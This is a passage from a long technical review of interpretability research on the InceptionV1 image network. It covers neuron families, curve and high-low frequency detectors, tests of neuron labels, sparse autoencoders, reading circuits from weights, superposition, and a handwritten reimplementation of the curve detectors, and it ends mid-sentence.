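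A complete catalogue makes these weaknesses visible, which a few selected circuits can't do. Readers of the survey could click on any neuron to see its weights to the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the previous layer and in the next one, including neurons that the team hadn't discussed. The team also released its labels as data files, so anyone could look up a neuron and dispute its label, or start with the neurons that the team hadn't placed in a family.

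But looking at the same pictures as the team can lead people to repeat its mistakes. For instance, photographs that strongly activate a neuron don't show what activates it moderately, so when Gorton later studied these layers, she sampled photographs from ten levels of activation.

### Labelling neurons automatically

An automatic method was already available for comparison. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes Network Dissection, a method published in 2017, as perhaps the first to write text descriptions of individual vision neurons automatically. It uses photographs in which people have labelled every pixel. For each neuron, it marks the area $M$ where the activation is high and compares it with the area $L$ that carries a given label:

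$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

A label's score for a neuron is the area shared by the neuron's active region and the labelled region, divided by the total area the two regions cover. The label with the highest score becomes the neuron's description. Suppose a neuron is active on 20 pixels of whiskers, on a cat that covers 400 pixels. Its score for "cat" is only 20/400, or 0.05, but that can still be the highest score if the dataset has no label for whiskers.

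The Clarity team found that an automatic labelling method associated neuron 372 in layer mixed3b with cats, but the neuron seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. The method also gave object labels, with weak scores, to neurons that looked like curve or boundary detectors, although the network could hardly recognize whole objects at such an early layer. An automatic method treats every neuron the same way, but it can only choose from descriptions that people have given it. The team could invent a new description, such as "high-low frequency", but risked choosing one that didn't fit.

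Later methods describe neurons more flexibly, using combinations such as "cat OR dog", weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", or sentences that a language model generates from what activates a neuron. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to improve its descriptions over several rounds and needs no training of its own. It labels neurons in newer networks such as vision transformers, and most work of this kind no longer uses InceptionV1.

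Another approach is to let a program find the groups and have people name them afterwards. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) collected activations from InceptionV1's first two layers, looked for the main directions in which they vary, and visualized points along each direction. The method recovered the known dimensions of an artificial set of Gabor filters, but its findings in InceptionV1 remained hypotheses because nobody knew the correct dimensions there.

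The closest thing to a second survey is Gorton's study of the same five layers with sparse autoencoders. Her program approximated the list of activations at each position as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i$ is the strength of that feature, and $b$ is a constant. A penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero. The program could use two to eight times as many features as there were neurons, so it could separate features that share a neuron.

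The survey did not assign neuron 44 in conv2d1 to a family. The autoencoder broke it down into brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton also found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered.

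Gorton's most informative case is neuron 3b:359, which the survey called a "double curve" detector because it responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder found a feature for each curve but also kept a double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a mistake, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The feature became weaker each time, while the features for single curves became stronger. This neuron, at least, probably combines two curve features rather than representing a separate "double curve" type.

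Gorton called the study a very early report and presented examples without testing how typical they were. In mixed3a and mixed3b, she studied only one branch of each block. So the study suggests that some of the unexplained neurons can be explained, but it doesn't show how many.

Gorton tested the families more directly in her next study, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024). She trained a program on mixed3b's activations for each photograph, shown in 16 rotations and their mirror images. The program learned how each feature would appear in all 32 versions. She counted two features as related if one matched the other after a rotation or reflection.

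A neuron that detects upward-facing curves can be shown each photograph in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. A photograph of an upward-facing curve gives activations of (1, 0, 0, 0), while one of a sideways-facing curve might give (0, 1, 0, 0). Shifting the second list by one place makes it match the first, so the two curves belong in the same group. A line gives (1, 0, 1, 0) on a line detector because it looks the same after half a turn.

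The features formed clusters on a map of these similarities, and the clusters largely matched the survey's families. An ordinary sparse autoencoder separated the families much less clearly. This is good evidence that families such as curves and boundaries aren't just categories the team found convenient. But the method assumes that rotated copies of a feature are related, so it can't show independently that they belong in one family. The cluster of divots and corners ranged gradually from curved to angular shapes, so any dividing line within it is somewhat arbitrary.

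The later layers of InceptionV1 are harder to sort. Bozoukov used a different kind of sparse autoencoder on them because ordinary ones can have many features that never activate. Nobody has catalogued the later layers as completely as the first five.

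## Testing what a neuron detects

Many labels in the survey of InceptionV1's early layers are based on a few minutes of looking at pictures. The Clarity team collected much more evidence for a few neurons, especially the curve detectors in mixed3b. *Zoom In* summarizes that evidence as seven arguments and recommends them as a toolkit for testing other features. Several of the methods come from neuroscience. Brian Wandell, one of the neuroscientists who advised the team, had urged the team in 2019 to use tuning curves and to study families of neurons together.

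### Seven tests

Each test can expose a different mistake in the claim that a neuron detects curves:

| Test | Mistake it can expose | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize a picture (feature visualization) | The real cause is something that merely accompanies curves in photographs | A second trigger that activates the neuron less strongly |
| Look at photographs (dataset examples) | Photographs activate the neuron for a different reason than optimized pictures do | Things that nearly always appear together with curves |
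| Draw artificial curves (synthetic examples) | The neuron also needs a certain colour, texture or object | A trigger that nobody thinks of drawing |
| Rotate photographs and record the whole family (joint tuning) | The neurons detect different things that only look related | Something else in the photographs that rotates with the curve |
| Read the weights from the previous layer | The neuron has a second cause | The combined effect of many small weights |
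| Read the weights to the next layer | The network uses the neuron for something unrelated to curves | Wrong labels in the next layer |
| Set all the weights by hand and compare | The explanation leaves out something the neuron needs | Differences on pictures outside the comparison |

One test isn't enough to tell what a neuron detects. The curve detector 3b:379 responds strongly to a bare arc on a plain background, but many of the photographs that activate it most strongly are of clocks, so someone who looked only at photographs might call it a clock detector.

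The three tests that use weights depend on labels for other neurons. If the team had misread the early curve detectors in mixed3a, the weights from those detectors to mixed3b could seem to confirm a wrong label there too. The other four tests need only pictures and activations, so they provide a partly independent check. Olah and colleagues conclude from the seven tests together that any other trigger must be rare or weak, but they don't claim to have ruled out every one.

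### Ten curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, June 2020) applied most of these tests to ten neurons in mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one preferred orientation. They are convenient to study because curves are easy to draw and only a few layers separate the neurons from the pixels.

Cammarata and colleagues point out that "this neuron detects curves" can mean that curves themselves cause the response, that curves of many sizes and colours do so, that nothing else does, or that the ten neurons together cover every orientation. Researchers can accept some of these claims and reject others. It is fairly easy to show that a strong activation almost always means a curve, but much harder to show that the neuron has no other function.

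Optimized pictures for these neurons always contained curves, even with the diversity term, which is good evidence that the neurons don't respond to a mixture of things as the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55 does. "Curve" is a good label for them but an incomplete description, because the pictures also revealed a preference that nobody had looked for. Small lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, and the team called this "combing". The lines may reflect wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or they may be a side effect of how the network builds its detectors. A team that used a similar method on a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex also got a circular shape with lines pointing outwards, which is weak evidence that brains do something similar.

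### Do weak activations mean something else?

An optimized picture doesn't show whether the neuron also responds weakly to something unrelated, and weak responses are far more common than strong ones. Cammarata and colleagues studied this for neuron 3b:379. Its total before the ReLU averages about −200 over the dataset and is positive in only 11% of cases. Among those, the number of cases falls exponentially as the activation increases.

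The team sampled photographs from the neuron's whole range. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the preferred orientation, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Totals near zero came mostly from straight lines or pictures without arcs. The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. One would expect this gradual change from a curve detector.

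Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing their activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and pictures with no curve. The sample drew equally from each band of 100 activation units so that it included enough of the rare photographs that strongly activated the neuron. The groups separated cleanly by activation, but many photographs in which he saw no curve still activated the neuron.

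How much these cases matter depends on how one counts them. If every activation counts equally, weak ones dominate, and most of them don't come from clear curves. The team preferred to weight each activation by its size. If $p(a)$ is the probability density of activation $a$, the neuron's average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \int a\,p(a)\,da$$

so activations near $a$ contribute in proportion to $a\,p(a)$. For example, suppose a neuron is silent at 890 of 1,000 positions, has an activation of 1 at 100 positions, and has an activation of 20 at the other 10. The strong cases make up only 9% of the times it fires, but they provide 200 of its total output of 300, or 67%.

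By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output, which is less than one might expect from the label "curve detector". Cammarata and colleagues think the rest is due to labelling errors and noisy photographs that make the neuron misfire. To support this, they multiplied the activations in mixed3a by their weights to see which neurons had contributed to the response. They then optimized a picture to activate those neurons in proportion to the absolute values of their contributions. The pictures often showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether a subtle curve was real. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that 3b:379 seems to be better than a person at detecting curves in these cases.

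That may be right, but a network that finds curves where people don't could also be making mistakes. Optimization can turn a slight response in mixed3a into an obvious curve in the picture. A better check would have been to have a second person label the same photographs without knowing what the neuron was supposed to detect. The labelling also covered only one of the ten neurons. There is therefore strong evidence against a common second function, but not about what the neuron does when it fires weakly.

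### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs don't come with labels for radius and orientation, so the team drew its own curves and varied both. The best drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. This is less extraordinary than it would be for a bell curve, because the activations follow an exponential distribution, which has many more extreme values. Tighter curves activated a neuron over a wider range of orientations. This is expected, because a tight arc turns through more directions, and a full circle contains a curve in every orientation.

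The neurons also responded to curves in different colours and to filled shapes. Texture can't explain these responses, because a drawn arc has no fur, wood grain or brushed metal. This is relevant to the objection that vision networks respond mainly to texture.

The team also tested whether the neurons would respond to any shape with the right orientation. The neurons respond a little to straight edges, which are like curves with an infinite radius, so the team drew angles. A neuron responded when one side of an angle lined up with part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both sides did. When the team rounded off the angles step by step, the strongest activation rose at each step. The neurons seem to prefer curves, although they also respond to rough approximations.

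In the same drawings, changes in orientation or radius that a person can barely see sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve" therefore predicts the overall pattern of responses much better than the response to any one picture. Cammarata and colleagues found similar fragility as early as the second layer, and suspected that someone who could change every pixel would find much worse cases.

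For the joint tuning test, they rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons and recorded the activations of all ten. Each neuron's tuning curve, a plot of its activation against orientation, had a bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped responding, another began. If a neuron for upward-facing curves detected smiles instead, rotating a smile would stop it responding, but we would not expect a neighbouring neuron to start, since sideways smiles are rare.

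Tuning curves can still mislead. In the next layer, neuron 4a:406 looks like a curve detector that also responds at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so it is better described as a tilted-circle detector. The article uses it to illustrate that labels can be a matter of judgement, because abstract shapes begin to turn into objects in this layer.

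*Curve Circuits* (2021) reported the last of the seven tests, in which handwritten detectors approximated the learned ones over a range of radii and orientations.

The team expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. At that rate nobody could test 10,000 neurons, but Cammarata and colleagues say that they understood the basics at first glance, and that an optimized picture and some photographs are usually enough to find a family's main function. This worked for curves, but a quick look can also give too narrow an answer, as it did with the fur detector 4a:143.

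### A detector that nobody expected

The team also tested the high-low frequency detectors, which it hadn't expected to find. These are fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurred patterns on the other.

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, optimized pictures kept the contrast between high and low frequencies even with the diversity term. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one neuron showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers or the latticework of a microphone. The neuron also responded to the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark. Some of these changes in texture don't occur at the edge of an object, so "boundary detector" would be the wrong label, although the bird and the microphone alone would have supported it.

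The researchers then made artificial pictures with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the orientation and the ratio between the two patterns' frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

The weights from the previous layer gave the same answer. For every detector, the strongest weights came from the same two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse textures. A simplified version of a detector is

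$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_L - F_R + C_R - C_L)$$

where $F$ and $C$ are the amounts of fine and coarse texture and the subscripts stand for the left and right halves of the window. A sharp bird on the left and a blurred background on the right give $F_L = C_R = 1$, and so an activation of 2. Fine texture everywhere gives $F_L = F_R = 1$, which cancels to 0. With the bird on the right, the total is −2, which the ReLU changes to 0.

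To check the labels for the two groups, the researchers showed each group patterns with a single frequency and rotated them. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and rotation had little effect on either. The high-frequency group, which detects fine texture, also responded slightly to bright green and magenta. This may explain why the finely patterned sides of the optimized pictures were always green and magenta. The account of the two groups left some details unexplained, such as a neuron that already detects texture contrast in one orientation but apparently contributes only as a detector of fine texture.

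The researchers ranked the neurons in the next layer by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 help to detect boundaries. Negative weights are useful too, because they inhibit a neuron when there is a boundary where an object should be continuous.

So the network uses texture to find the outline of an object. This makes the debate over whether networks rely on texture or shape less clear-cut, since a detector can respond to texture and still provide information about shape. The evidence for these neurons is a little thinner than for curve detectors, because the article has no hand-labelled photographs at weak activations and no handwritten replacement. But the optimized pictures, photographs, drawings and weights are all consistent.

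### A similar feature in mice

Some neuroscientists had suggested to the Clarity team that high-low frequency detectors might exist in animals' brains. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar in the first visual area of the mouse cortex. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of neurons, and trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they then optimized 20 pictures to differ as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum. This closely resembles feature visualization with a diversity term, except that they could show the pictures to the same mice and measure the real neurons.

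On average, the pictures produced 75% of the response to the single best picture. Many neurons had a window with two parts, one that responded to any piece of a particular texture and one that responded only to a fixed pattern. Blanking out the textured part of the best picture reduced the response to 33%, and blanking out the fixed part reduced it to 74%. In about three quarters of neurons, the textured part responded best to finer detail.

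Ding and colleagues then took pictures of birds, replaced both the bird and the background with stripes, and ran them through the network that stood in for the mice. For 99% of the neurons, the most effective picture contained an object boundary, and for 39% the two sides of that boundary differed only in stripe frequency. Textbooks describe cells in this area as responding to edges between light and dark. In the Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026), Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, says that differences in texture and frequency are the signals needed to separate an object from its background.

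The paper states that these neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. This is some of the best evidence yet for universality, because shared training on ImageNet can't explain the similarity. It isn't quite a successful prediction, because the researchers were looking for any kind of variation that a neuron tolerates, and nobody had specified in advance what would count as a match. The match is also incomplete, since general detectors of coarse texture supply the coarse side in InceptionV1, while the mouse neurons respond best to a specific pattern there. The study also doesn't show that the mouse brain combines fine and coarse detectors with the same pattern of weights, as the claim about circuits would require.

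### Dogs' heads and the texture objection

High-level features are harder to test because it is difficult to draw a dog's head and vary one property at a time. For the neuron that responds to dogs' heads at any angle, Olah and colleagues consider the photographs, together with the optimized picture, whose geometry is impossible for a real dog, "already quite a strong argument". They also suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles, but *Zoom In* reports no results from this test.

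The objection about texture is much stronger for dogs' heads than for curves. Dogs' heads have fur, wet noses and dark eyes, and a neuron that detected only a jumble of these would respond to most of the same photographs as one that detected heads. It would probably also produce a strange optimized picture. Olah and colleagues admit that people often lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object.

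Their best reply comes from the weights. Over several layers, the network has separate neurons for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. A detector for a jumble of textures wouldn't need this structure. But parts of heads also influence the later neurons directly, bypassing the left and right versions, so the weights show that arrangement matters but not how much.

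Researchers could test whether a "dog head" neuron responds to the arrangement of a head's parts by cutting photographs of dogs' heads into pieces, shuffling the pieces, and measuring how far the activation falls. If it hardly fell, "dog head" would be the wrong label. A large fall still wouldn't settle the wider dispute about shape and texture, because a network can contain good shape detectors and base most of its answers on texture.

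### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors don't cover all orientations equally. Plotted around a circle, their tuning curves leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues thought double curve detectors such as 3b:359 helped fill the gaps.

When Gorton repeated the drawn-curve test on her sparse autoencoder's features, the additional curve detectors responded most strongly to orientations between those of the known curve neurons. The network spreads these in-between orientations over several neurons, so applying all seven tests to every neuron in the layer could still miss some curve detectors.

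Her method had a similar limitation, because it covered only one branch of mixed3b. When she later trained an autoencoder on the whole layer, no feature was confined to that branch, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weights there. A study of one branch can therefore miss features for much the same reason that a study of single neurons can, though this doesn't invalidate the new curve detectors.

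Separate directions may not be the right unit either. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that researchers often use sparse autoencoders as if concepts were independent directions, although growing evidence suggests that many concepts lie on continuous, often curved shapes. The orientation of a curve in an image is an obvious candidate, since it can change smoothly through a full circle.

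Suppose a layer represents a curve's orientation $\theta$ with two numbers, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The direction $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ then has the activation

$$\cos\theta\cos\varphi + \sin\theta\sin\varphi = \cos(\theta - \varphi)$$

which is highest when the curve has orientation $\varphi$. Every direction in this plane is a curve detector. Ten neurons would give ten of them, and a "missing" detector would just be a direction along which no neuron happens to lie.

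*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tests this idea with a method that looks for small groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single directions. In InceptionV1, one block stayed active for curves in every orientation and represented the whole circle of orientations. The paper splits the block's response into waves that repeat once, twice or more often as a curve makes a full turn. Adding the faster waves can make a detector more selective. At 60 degrees, $\cos\theta$ is still half its maximum, while $\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta$ has fallen to 0. The paper also compares how this block and the brain's early visual areas represent orientation.

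In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post about the work, Fel, Kowal and Byun argue that neurons and sparse autoencoders both give a fragmented view of one continuous feature. They also use the wave that repeats twice to explain why some families of curve neurons in InceptionV1 respond the same way after half a turn. Cammarata, who labelled the photographs for the 2020 article, is among the contributors.

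If they are right, the claim in *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions needs revising, at least for curves. The explanation of the half-turn neurons is useful support because the researchers weren't looking for it. But a method designed to find multidimensional features will tend to find them, and Fel and colleagues describe such a method as a hypothesis about how a model organizes its representations. Individual neurons are also still worth studying, because InceptionV1 applies ReLU to each neuron separately. The next layer therefore receives the outputs of particular curve detectors, and the weights that build and use those detectors belong to individual neurons.

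## Reading an algorithm from the weights

Once researchers trust the labels on two neurons, they can read the weights between them almost like a line of code. *Visualizing Weights*, published in February 2021, collects the Clarity team's methods for doing this. It notes that researchers often print the weights of a vision network's first layer but rarely look at those of later layers. First-layer weights connect directly to red, green and blue, so they look like small colour pictures. Weights contain more information than a map of a brain's connections, which shows which neurons are joined but not whether one excites or inhibits the other, or how strongly.

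### One connection at a time

A convolutional layer stores its weights in a four-dimensional array, with two dimensions for relative position, one for the incoming channel and one for the outgoing channel. The weights between one incoming channel and one outgoing channel form a small grid. Researchers draw this grid with different colours for positive and negative weights, and put a feature visualization of each neuron beside it to identify the neuron, much as a variable name identifies a variable in code. They usually start with the incoming channels that have the largest weights, positive or negative.

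The simplest of the three circuits in *Zoom In* connects the early curve detectors in mixed3a to the full curve detectors in mixed3b. The full detectors look at a window 5 positions wide, so each connection is a 5 by 5 grid. Here is a made-up grid for two detectors that both prefer the top of an arch:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

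The positive weights form an arch. If an arch in the picture activates the early detector with a strength of 1 at all seven positions with positive weights, it adds 8 to the later neuron's total. A straight line across the top row might activate the early detector at half strength, which adds only 2. The later neuron therefore detects short arcs lying along a longer one.

The real grids have this structure, with a curve of positive weights surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The weights from an early detector for the opposite orientation are negative all along the curve. If the early and later detectors have close but unequal orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the orientations match better. The pattern also rotates with the later detector's preferred orientation, a symmetry described in the next section.

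Line detectors also feed into the full curve detectors, which the next layer uses to detect complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. Olah and colleagues consider these the main connections, though there are many smaller ones.

### Multiplying through a bottleneck

InceptionV1's stored weights do not contain such a 5 by 5 grid. A large window needs many weights when a layer has many channels, so the branches with 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 windows first reduce the number of channels with a 1 by 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately. In the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b, this step reduces 256 incoming channels to 32, which 96 detectors then take as input. The two steps together use about 85,000 weights, while a direct connection would use about 614,000.

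The bottleneck channels tend to be polysemantic, because so much information has to fit into so few of them. Researchers therefore skip them and multiply the two sets of weights together. If $U_{m,d}$ is the weight from incoming channel $d$ to bottleneck channel $m$, and $V_{m,i,j}$ is the weight from that bottleneck channel to the detector at position $(i, j)$, the combined weight is

$$W_{d,i,j} = \sum_m V_{m,i,j}\, U_{m,d}$$

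Take two incoming channels, $c$ for early curves and $l$ for lines, and two bottleneck channels, $b_1 = c + l$ and $b_2 = c - l$. Suppose the detector's window has three positions in a row, with weights of (1, 2, 1) on $b_1$ and (1, 0, 1) on $b_2$. Neither list means much, because both bottleneck channels mix curves with lines. Multiplying out gives

- for curves, (1 + 1, 2 + 0, 1 + 1) = (2, 2, 2)
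- for lines, (1 − 1, 2 − 0, 1 − 1) = (0, 2, 0)

So the detector looks for curves at all three positions and for a line in the middle.

This calculation ignores the ReLU that the network applies to the bottleneck channels. Suppose there is a line but no curve at the left position, so $c = 0$ and $l = 1$. Then $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = -1$, and the combined weights predict a contribution of 0. In the network, the ReLU changes $b_2$ to 0, so the real contribution is 1. With a curve and no line, both bottleneck channels are positive and the prediction of 2 is exact. The approximation's accuracy depends on how often the ReLU changes something important.

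### Dogs' heads facing left and right

The circuit for dogs' heads spans four layers. The pathways for left- and right-facing heads stay separate for three of those layers and inhibit each other. They then join, and the neurons at the end respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

If $l$ and $r$ are the evidence for a head facing left and one facing right, a simplified version of the final neuron is

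$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(l - r) + \mathrm{ReLU}(r - l)$$

Either kind of evidence alone gives an activation of 1, but both together give 0, so the circuit behaves somewhat like XOR (one or the other, but not both). A plain sum, $l + r$, would give 2 for a picture with features of both.

In the grids for the joining step, the positive regions for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts meet at the same point. The directions differ because a head facing left lies to the right of its snout and one facing right lies to the left.

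Because there are also more direct routes from parts of heads to the final neurons, it is unclear how much the two pathways matter. Olah reports in his slides that the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, and that the network then misclassified animals facing right. This result matches what the reading of the circuit predicts and suggests that the direct routes can't fully make up for the loss. Animals facing left are the natural control. They should be unaffected, or even a little easier to classify, because the missing detector no longer inhibits the left-facing pathway.

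### Neurons further apart

The same multiplication works across several layers. *Visualizing Weights* calls the results expanded weights and computes them as derivatives. The program replaces each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one, then computes how fast the later neuron's activation changes with the earlier one's. In a purely linear network, this derivative is exactly the product of the weights along each route between the two neurons, summed over all routes. With this method, the researcher doesn't need to know how the software stores the weights.

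Neuron 3b:208, for example, detects a black and white centre. Its strongest inputs are neurons in mixed3a that detect the absence of colour, which doesn't explain much by itself. The expanded weights go one layer further back, to conv2d2, and show that these inputs together detect a lack of colour in the centre of the window. If a colour detector has a weight of −2 to a black and white detector, which has a weight of 1.5 to 3b:208, that route contributes −3 to the expanded weight.

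Expanded weights are misleading when the ReLU does something essential. Boundary detectors such as 3b:345 respond to fine texture on either side of an edge, as long as the other side is coarse. They combine high-low frequency detectors facing opposite ways, much as the dog circuit combines two directions. With fine texture $F_L$ on the left and $F_R$ on the right, ignoring the ReLUs gives

$$(F_L - F_R) + (F_R - F_L) = 0$$

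so the boundary detector seems not to depend on fine texture at all. In fact, fine texture excites it in some pictures and inhibits it in others. Someone who multiplied out the dog-head weights would make the same mistake, and conclude that left-facing heads have no effect on the final neuron.

*Visualizing Weights* suggests other measures for such cases. A researcher can compute the derivative for a particular picture without removing the ReLUs. If $F_L = 1$ and $F_R = 0$, the detector facing right is inactive, and the derivative with respect to $F_L$ is 1. A researcher can also look for the largest derivative that any picture can produce, or collect derivatives from many pictures and sort them into typical cases. The article left these methods for a later one. They give up some of the appeal of weights, which is that the same numbers apply to every picture.

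According to the article, expanded weights across several layers also typically form smooth shapes that resemble electron orbitals, and nobody knows how to interpret these shapes.

### Reducing many weights to a few

A single neuron has too many weights to read one by one. In the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b, each neuron has 25 × 256 = 6,400 weights after the bottleneck is multiplied out. Matrix factorization, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used to group activations, can also group weights. The simplest version reduces the incoming channels to three groups and displays a neuron's weights as one small picture, with the groups in red, green and blue. The picture shows whether the neuron has learned a spatial pattern, but not what the pattern means.

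A feature visualization of each group helps show what the group represents. This works best for families whose members use the same few components, such as the high-low frequency detectors, which all use fine and coarse textures.

*Visualizing Weights* describes several drawbacks of the method. A group can be polysemantic. In a boundary detector, the basic method groups together high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways, which hides the direction each one faces, and a reader needs that information. The network also applies ReLU to each neuron rather than each group, so a group's output is harder to follow through the next step. And if every neuron gets its own groups, the explanations can't be combined until someone converts the groups back into neurons.

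### The car detector and superposition

The third circuit leads to the car detector 4c:447, whose strongest inputs detect windows, car bodies and wheels. *Visualizing Weights* makes the circuit readable by treating the weights at each spatial position as a direction in the previous layer and visualizing that direction. This produces a grid of pictures with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The method would fail for a neuron that responds to two unrelated things at the same position, because one picture would have to show both.

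A simplified car detector might have weights of 1 for windows at the top and −1 for windows at the bottom, with the signs reversed for wheels. An upright car then gives a total of 2. An upside-down car gives −2, which the ReLU changes to 0, even though it has the same parts.

In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This surprised Olah and colleagues, who had expected the network to keep a separate car detector. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network use fewer neurons for some features and save the rest for more important tasks.

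A small example shows how this can work. Let $p$ and $q$ be the evidence for a poodle's head and a beagle's head at one position, and $c$ the evidence for a car. Two neurons store all three features:

$$h_1 = p + c \qquad h_2 = q + c$$

The next layer can recover them with

$$\text{poodle} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) \qquad \text{beagle} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1) \qquad \text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

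A car alone gives $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, so the car output is 1 and both dog outputs are 0. A poodle alone gives $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, so only the poodle output is active. But if both dogs appear at the same position, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 1, and the next layer detects a car and no dogs. If a poodle and a car appear together, the car output is 2, twice what it should be. The method therefore depends on the features rarely occurring together. Olah and colleagues say the same of their own case, where the network can recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't co-occur.

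When a layer stores more features than it has neurons, the features can interfere less if the layer is larger. A layer of $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Two random directions in a layer of 1,000 neurons typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, so a feature stored along one adds little to the activation along the other.

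The car circuit is good evidence about where polysemantic neurons come from. The network already had a pure car detector before it mixed cars with other features, so the mixing wasn't caused by an inability to detect cars and dogs separately. Olah and colleagues therefore call polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate". They believe the mixing saves neurons, but a single case can't show that this is why it happened.

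### Writing the curve detectors by hand

A person who can read an algorithm from a network's weights should be able to write it back in. *Curve Circuits*, published on January 30, 2021, describes how the curve detectors work from the pixels up and then builds an imitation, which it calls an "artificial artificial neural network". The learned algorithm runs as follows:

1. The first layer supplies Gabor filters.
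2. Combinations of these filters form "proto-lines", rough versions of line detectors.
3. Proto-lines build more reliable line detectors, which respond when several pieces lie along one line.
4. Lines that turn a little from one position to the next build the early curve detectors.
5. Lines and early curves together build the full curve detectors of mixed3b.

The weights follow much the same rule at each stage. A detector for a larger shape has positive weights from detectors for smaller shapes wherever the smaller shape would lie along the larger one, tangent to it. An arch detector, for example, has positive weights from detectors for a level line at the top, a rising line on the left and a falling line on the right.

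The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but each family consists of rotated copies of roughly the same detector, so explaining one member largely explains the others and shrinks the task about fiftyfold. Olah wrote the imitation, and Cammarata, who had studied the line detectors and the other early families in detail, expanded it for the article. Olah describes it as a small Python program that fills in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers.

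The team called this a "clean room" reimplementation, a term from software for reproducing a product from a description of what it does, without copying its code. Every number in the reimplementation came from the team's explanation of the curve detectors, so an essential step missing from the explanation should have been missing from the result too. Copying InceptionV1's weights would have reproduced the detectors perfectly without testing whether anyone understood them.

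The handwritten neurons responded approximately as the learned ones did to drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to changes in colour and texture. The handwritten program was written to detect shapes, while the learned network's shape detectors also take in increasingly complicated information about texture from layer to layer. Some of the smaller weights that the explanation leaves out probably handle texture, and they would matter more for photographs than for drawings.

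The comparison therefore supports the claim that lines and early curves arranged along tangents are enough to produce neurons that behave much like the curve detectors on simple pictures. It doesn't show that the rest of InceptionV1 could use the handwritten neurons in place of its own. Testing that would require measuring the network's accuracy when intact, with the curve detectors removed, and with the handwritten ones in their place. The share of the lost accuracy that the replacements recovered would measure how much of the useful behaviour the explanation captures. If removing the curve detectors reduced accuracy only slightly, the result would be largely inconclusive, as it would be in the removal test that Leavitt and Morcos proposed.

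### How much the small weights matter

The curve detectors were a favourable case. *Curve Detectors* had established what they detect before the team explained how they work, and their inputs were also understood, so few of the large weights were hard to interpret. *Visualizing Weights* concedes, however, that nobody knows how much of the explanation lies in the small weights.

Whether a neuron's small weights can be ignored depends on their signs as well as their size. Suppose 50 of a neuron's 6,400 weights are 1, the other 6,350 have a size of 0.02, and every input has an activation of 1. The large weights contribute 50. If the signs of the small weights are random, their contributions mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1.6. If the small weights are all positive, they contribute 127, more than the large weights. An explanation based only on the 50 large weights would look equally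 convincing in both cases.

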